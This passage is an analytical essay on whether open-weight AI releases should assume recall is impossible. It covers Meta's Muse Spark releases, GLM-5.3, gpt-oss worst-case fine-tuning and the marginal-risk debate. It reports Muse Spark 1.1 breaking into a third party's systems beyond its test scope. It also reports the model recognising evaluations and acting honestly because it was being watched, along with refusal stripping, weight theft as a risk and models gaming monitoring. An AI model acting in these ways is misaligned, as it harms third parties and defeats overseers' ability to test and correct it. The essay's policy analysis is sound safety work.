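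Meta argues that loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, though Meta could shut down only a model it hosts. The framework also lists a model stealing its own weights and escaping containment as an emerging risk. An open release also puts the weights outside Meta's control.

After release, Meta's duties are mostly to report information. It promises to update a model's safety report promptly if the model is involved in a major incident, or if Meta changes it from a closed deployment to an open release. Meta does not promise to recall the model or release a corrected version.

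By October 2026 Meta was using a third name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta cited this framework and wrote that the model had met the thresholds for release. The announcement describes the framework as covering the most severe risks but gives no rule for stopping development, so it does not establish whether this third version kept the duty to stop.

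### Muse Spark and the break-in

Meta's first major release under the April framework was Muse Spark, which it offered only as a hosted model. Meta's evaluators rated the model's chemical and biological capability as likely high risk before safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the risk remaining after safeguards acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. This followed the framework, which allows Meta to deploy a high-risk model once it has reduced the risk.

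The judgement applied to a model with Meta's protections in place. Some of these were built into the system around the model, so they would not automatically come with published weights. The rating before safeguards is therefore a better guide to what a determined person could do with a published copy.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that a near-launch version of Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Good scores on honesty tests are weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested, though the finding doesn't show that Muse Spark would have behaved badly elsewhere.

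Meta then updated the model to Muse Spark 1.1. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the company offered the update in Meta AI and to outside developers through an API, and assessed it under the April framework.

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's system during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an independent company that runs such tests for Meta, had accidentally given the model internet access by misconfiguring the test environment. The model then exploited a security flaw in a third party's service, as Meta acknowledged in Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). People familiar with the incident identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the other company's internal systems, according to *Meta旗下AI模型据悉在网络安全测试期间黑入一家公司* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面). Meta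 was still investigating and promised a full account once it had the facts.

The incident is hard to classify. Nobody appears to have deliberately used the model to attack the company, so it was not ordinary misuse. But the model was taking a hacking test, and may only have been pursuing its assigned task against a target its testers never meant it to reach. The incident is therefore weak evidence of a hidden aim, but better evidence that the model could compromise a real system and that a mistake in the test environment was enough to let it do so. Reuters contrasted the case with one at OpenAI, where an agent got onto the internet on its own through a previously unknown flaw.

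The break-in alone does not show that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high or critical level, since Meta's cyber outcomes involve much greater harm. But it was a reason to review the model's safety report, which the April framework requires Meta to update after a major incident. Because Meta hosted Muse Spark 1.1, it could still restrict the model or take it offline.

### The release of Muse Spark Open

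Five days after disclosing the break-in, Meta announced a renewed focus on open weights. It released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA. Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark, which means it trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. According to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, Meta assessed the model for loss of control as well as weapons and cyber risks, and rated its chemical and biological risk moderate or lower.

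Meta published the larger model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta's engineers explained in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that Meta had given the Muse Spark 1.2 weights extra safety training so that the model would better resist misuse without the protections of Meta's own system. Meta thus recognised that the open version needed different safeguards from the hosted one.

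Extra safety training does not reveal what the model can do after someone removes that training. To find out, Meta would have to remove the safeguards, or train the model further in dangerous subjects, and test it again. The April framework called for such further training before an open release. In its October announcement, Meta reported strong safeguards and said the model met its release thresholds, but did not mention a test with the safeguards removed. Its engineers did not mention one in their post either. The announcement referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. From these two posts, readers could not tell whether Meta had measured what the model can do without its safeguards, which is the risk that matters most for an open release.

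Neither post mentioned the August break-in. That incident involved version 1.1, so it does not show that version 1.2 would have behaved the same way. But under the April framework, Meta considers incidents involving other relevant models when it assesses a model's remaining risk. An earlier member of the same family, tested months before, seems relevant. Meta could have explained what it had learned from the break-in and whether it had repeated the test on version 1.2, or why it considered the incident irrelevant.

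The question was more urgent than for a hosted model because Meta could not recall this one. Meta listed seven companies that were serving the model and four platforms that offered the weights for download. It also advertised that the model could run on two Apple desktop computers. Others soon began making derivatives, such as the version for local use on Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* page.

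Meta kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary, and Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). That decision preserved Meta's ability to withdraw Muse Wonder, whether or not the model would have reached the critical level.

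## Whether release decisions should assume that recall is impossible

Many safety researchers think developers should value the ability to withdraw a model more highly before they give it up. *Beyond the Binary* and Zhang both argue along these lines, and the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Some serious flaws come to light only after a model is in wide use.
2. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall every copy.
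3. A flaw that testers miss therefore does more harm in an open-weight model than in the same model on its developer's servers.
4. The more harm a missed flaw would do, the surer a developer should be that there isn't one.
5. So a developer needs stronger evidence of safety to publish a model's weights than to host it.

The first two premises are well supported. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and DeepSeek's R1 had been public for five months when Anthropic published its blackmail results. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, that people keep using the flawed copies and that the harm would not have happened without them.

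Derivatives make it harder to gather evidence before release. A developer tests one set of weights, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passes may have derivatives that would fail, and nobody has to test those before using them. A developer who assumes recall is impossible therefore has to test likely derivatives too.

### The worst version of gpt-oss

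Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a near-final version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least $1 million worth of computing, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

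They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from public competitions.

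The biology training partly worked. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The hacking training barely helped. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

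OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the capability level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about the retrained gpt-oss. The company also examined whether the release would advance open models' abilities in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

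This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and their tools basic, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI would not publish the scores that would have counted as High, so outsiders can see how the model scored but not what result would have stopped the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its text before publication.

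The tests also concern misuse. Wallace and colleagues measured what a person could make the model do, which reveals little about whether it would deceive an honest user. Thinking Machines tested its open-weight model Inkling more broadly in 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company repeated the refusal-stripping exercise and had Apollo Research test for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

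Few developers go this far. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met practices 1 to 4, and most met none. This is partly because the science is young. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning, but notes that nobody yet knows how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously.

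### Three weeks with GLM-5.3

Besides testing more, a developer can delay releasing the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled settings (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

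Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training its predecessor further. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, this raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, a larger increase than Z.ai had intended. This is a good reason to examine a finished model before publishing it.

The weights appeared on 4 September, so the pause lasted three weeks. It gave defenders a head start, and Z.ai could still have decided against the release during that time. In late October, when nobody could withdraw the model any more, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Z.ai's testers already knew the model was strong at this kind of work, so the report doesn't show that they missed anything.

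Z.ai's stated worry was hacking, and a three-week pause suits that worry better than misalignment, which might emerge slowly in ordinary use.

### Harm that would happen anyway

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues raised an influential objection. They argued for measuring marginal risk, so that publishing a model that only repeats what people can already get easily counts as adding little harm, even if publication is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in favour of this test. The test measures how much harm a release causes, so it is compatible with the argument from irreversibility, which concerns how long the harm lasts.

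The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured how far open models trail hosted ones at hacking. It compared open models with earlier hosted ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, matched hosted models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from just under seven months earlier on the long attack. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

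An objector can argue from this estimate that holding a model back gains only about half a year before somebody else's open model can do the same things. AISI thinks defenders need that half-year to prepare. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI cautions that it doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two hosted models made in April 2026.

A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 that July suggested a wider gap. The open model never achieved the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 was still the strongest open model on that test. A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 overtook it on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, scoring 54.4 per cent against Kimi K3's 32.2.

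One good reply to the marginal-risk objection is that small increases in risk add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned even though they gave marginal risk extra weight. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit on risk.

Marginal risk is a better measure for misuse than for misalignment. An attacker who can't get one model will use another, so much of the harm happens anyway. But if a hospital's model deceives its staff, the relevant comparison is with whatever the hospital would have used instead, not with a rival model that is good at hacking. If that alternative is honest, the release caused all of the harm.

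### Outside scrutiny

Open weights also help people find flaws, and a flaw found early does less damage. Thinking Machines argues that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. In one case, researchers found they could remove a model's refusals by altering a single direction in its internal activity. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research.

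Public release lets outsiders find flaws in a model, but this weakens the argument for caution less than it first appears to, because finding a flaw does not repair the copies already published. The developer can also get some of the benefit before publication by giving vetted researchers full access to the weights, as Thinking Machines recommends. That review would lack the breadth of a public release, in which someone the developer would never have thought to invite may find the problem.

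### Spreading power

Mark Zuckerberg argued in August 2026 that open weights would help balance power by spreading advanced AI widely instead of concentrating it in a few hands. Thinking Machines warns that without strong open models, expertise will collect in a few laboratories and leave everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

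On this view, it is partly a benefit that open models can't be recalled. AISI notes that users can depend on an open model because its provider can't change or discontinue it. The export order that cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026 could not have cut off people running their own copies of a model. The power to recall a deceptive model would also let a company withdraw a useful one for bad reasons, or because a government tells it to.

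Spreading copies of one model gives only limited support to the argument that open release spreads power. A thousand firms running the same weights are independent of the developer but share its mistakes, so if the model is misaligned, they may all have the same problem at once. The argument is stronger when there are many different open models, but it gives little guidance on whether a particular model is ready for release.

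### Who has to prove what

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, would put the burden of proof on those who want to stop a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, he accepts that irreversibility is the best argument for restricting open weights, but he wants a government to have clear evidence on two points before it blocks a release. Publishing the model must make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it must meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed that line, though he expected one eventually would.

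Buytaert proposes instead to regulate each party for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosting platforms for recording where a model came from, and companies that build products with it for what they allow it to do. This is a serious answer to misalignment because a firm can contain a flawed model by limiting what it can reach and do, but it works only for firms that set those limits.

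Buytaert's position conflicts with the safety researchers' less than it seems to, because he is writing about what a government may forbid and they are mostly writing about what a developer should choose. A state might need extraordinary evidence to ban a release that a careful company would decline to make on much weaker evidence. They disagree mainly about releases by careless companies. Under Buytaert's test, a model that deceives its users in harmful but undramatic ways would stay available, and if the evidence of catastrophe arrived only after publication, a ban would come too late.

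### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote with Z.ai in November 2026 is notable because Z.ai publishes some of the strongest open models. Tse and colleagues accept the core of the safety researchers' argument. They call open release one-directional and treat worst-case fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before it. They also want lower danger thresholds for open models, because a level of ability that is tolerable behind a developer's safeguards may be too dangerous once anyone can remove them. A skilled team can strip out those safeguards once and repost the model for people who could not have done it themselves.

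They sort models into three zones. A green-zone model is safe enough to publish even if someone later modifies it maliciously. A yellow-zone model calls for restricted or staged access, and a red-zone model calls for suspending the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remedy they can offer is action by the wider ecosystem.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness makes worse because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that openness worsens it. They do include it in the red lines they borrow from an earlier framework, and they promise to add it to their list of risks if the evidence changes. The omission is defensible up to a point, since hosted models can also be misaligned and the most capable models are still hosted.

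But this is hard to reconcile with what they write about accidents. They warn that when many products depend on a few open models, flaws reach all those products but fixes may not. One of their examples of such a flaw is an ability to game monitoring after deployment. A model that can do that is harder to supervise and correct, which is a large part of what loss of control means. Their reasoning therefore implies that openness could worsen this risk by keeping flawed copies running, even if it doesn't make the flaw more likely.

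The case for assuming that recall is impossible rests on argument rather than measurement, so Tse and colleagues are right that the evidence is thin. But direct evidence would probably come from a misaligned model that people kept using after its developer had tried to withdraw it, and a framework that treats release as irreversible shouldn't need to wait for that.

### A worked sum

A rough calculation helps to show where the two sides part:

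Extra expected harm = chance of a serious flaw × harm per month × extra months in use × share of harm that would not occur anyway

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 0.05 chance of a serious flaw, the flaw would cause 10 units of harm a month, and people would go on using the flawed model for 24 extra months because nobody can recall it. Suppose also that publishing the weights, instead of hosting the model, brings a benefit worth 4 units.

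| Assumption | Calculation | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| None of the harm would occur anyway | 0.05 × 10 × 24 × 1 | 12 |
| Nine-tenths of it would occur anyway | 0.05 × 10 × 24 × 0.1 | 1.2 |
| A rival open model would cause the same harm after 7 months | 0.05 × 10 × 24 × 7/24 | 3.5 |
| Users replace the flawed model within 3 months | 0.05 × 10 × 3 × 1 | 1.5 |
| Better testing cuts the chance of a flaw to 0.02 | 0.02 × 10 × 24 × 1 | 4.8 |

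With a benefit of 4 units, the release is a mistake in the first case and justified in the second. People who stress marginal risk think the share is usually small. The third case uses the upper end of AISI's estimate for hacking and narrowly favours release, but it assumes that the rival will publish regardless of what others do. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others to justify its own release.

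In the fourth case, the hopeful one for misalignment, honest users want to get rid of the model. The fifth shows how much the safety researchers are asking of tests. If none of the harm would occur without publication, testing has to bring the chance of a serious flaw below 1 in 60 before the expected benefit of publishing exceeds the expected harm. If the developer could withdraw the model within a month, the chance would only have to be below 2 in 5. Zuckerberg's argument concerns the benefit, which he would put well above 4. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real model.

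The sum also treats a steady nuisance and a small chance of disaster as equal if their average harm is the same, though no benefit could make up for some disasters. It leaves out who benefits and who is harmed, and it covers only one release at a time.

It also omits the option of waiting. Suppose the developer first hosts the model for six months, giving up a quarter of the benefit, and finds and fixes four out of every five serious flaws. The chance of a flaw falls to 0.01, the extra harm to 2.4 units and the benefit to 3, so a release that was clearly wrong in the first case becomes just about acceptable. The assumption that six months of hosted use would expose that many flaws is a guess, and the three weeks that Z.ai took would presumably expose fewer.
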